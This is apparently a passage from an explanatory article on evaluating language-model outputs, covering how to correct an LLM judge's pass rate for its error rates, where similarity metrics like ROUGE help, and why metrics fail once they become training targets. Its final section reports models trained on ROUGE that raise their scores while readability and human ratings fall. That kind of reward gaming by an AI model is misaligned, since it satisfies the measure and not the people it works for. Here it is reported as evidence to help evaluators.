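share of good answers = (judge's pass rate − share of bad answers it passes) / (share of good answers it passes − share of bad answers it passes)

The distilled How2Score judge passed about 81% of good procedures and 20% of bad ones in its human test. If it passed 60% of a new model's procedures, the corrected estimate of the share that are good would be about 65%. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on the new model's procedures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these rates in a fuller statistical model, which can let them vary between kinds of answer.

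### Uses that don't require a certificate

hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most developers not to judge answers with these metrics at all. It recommends studying an application's actual errors and writing pass-or-fail tests for them. For an estate agent's assistant, for example, a test could check whether the homes it offers to show are available, which a similarity score would miss. But the page does recommend similarity for search and for measuring how varied a model's answers are.

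Similarity is also the right test when the wording matters. If a repair guide has to reproduce a manufacturer's warning, ROUGE-L can measure how much of the warning's text the guide includes. The reference must be the required text, not just one acceptable wording. For a short warning, checking for an exact match is simpler and stricter.

Developers can use these metrics to find unexpected changes between software versions. El Filali and Bedar explain that in this kind of testing, the absolute score matters less than how it changes. If an update shouldn't affect a model's recipes, a developer can score each new recipe against the old one and read those that changed most. Models often word an answer differently each time, so the developer first needs to compare two runs of the old version. Even then, a steady score doesn't prove that the update broke nothing.

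ROUGE-2 makes near-copies easy to find, because long texts rarely share most of their word pairs by accident. Evaluators can use it to remove duplicates from a test set or detect answers that reproduce a web page. However, they should not apply a person's verdict on one text to its near-copy, because the few words that differ may change that verdict.

A metric can also help choose which answers people should review. In the MS MARCO data, 29% of the answers with a ROUGE-L below 0.5 were wrong, compared with 24% of all answers. Reviewing low-scoring answers would therefore find modestly more errors than reviewing the same number of randomly chosen answers, but it would miss wrong answers that closely resemble the reference. The evaluator also needs a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate, because low-scoring answers are wrong more often than average.

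### When the metric becomes the target

A metric may stop agreeing with human ratings once developers train a model to raise its score, because training favours any answer that scores well, including answers that score higher than they deserve. Chaganty and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Conroy and Dang of systems in a summarization competition. Developers had tuned these systems until their ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but people rated the systems' summaries hardly any higher than before.

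In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher similarly found that, of three versions of a summarization model, the one with the highest ROUGE-1 score was the least readable. Training with ROUGE as the only reward raised ROUGE-1 from 38.30 to 41.16 but lowered the average readability rating from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. Training the model both to earn that reward and to imitate human summaries improved both measures, to 39.87 and 7.04.

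In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had a model write many summaries of the same post and kept the highest-scoring one. Selecting by ROUGE improved quality less, and stopped helping sooner, than selecting with a model trained on people's preferences. The study used early language models, and the more recent experiment described earlier, which used BLEU as a reward, had much better results.

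A developer who has trained a model on a metric needs new evidence before making claims about the new model, because thresholds and error rates measured on the old model's answers may no longer hold. The estimate that combines metric scores with human judgements remains unbiased if people check a new random sample of the new model's answers, but the metric may save fewer labels than before because its correlation with those judgements may have fallen.
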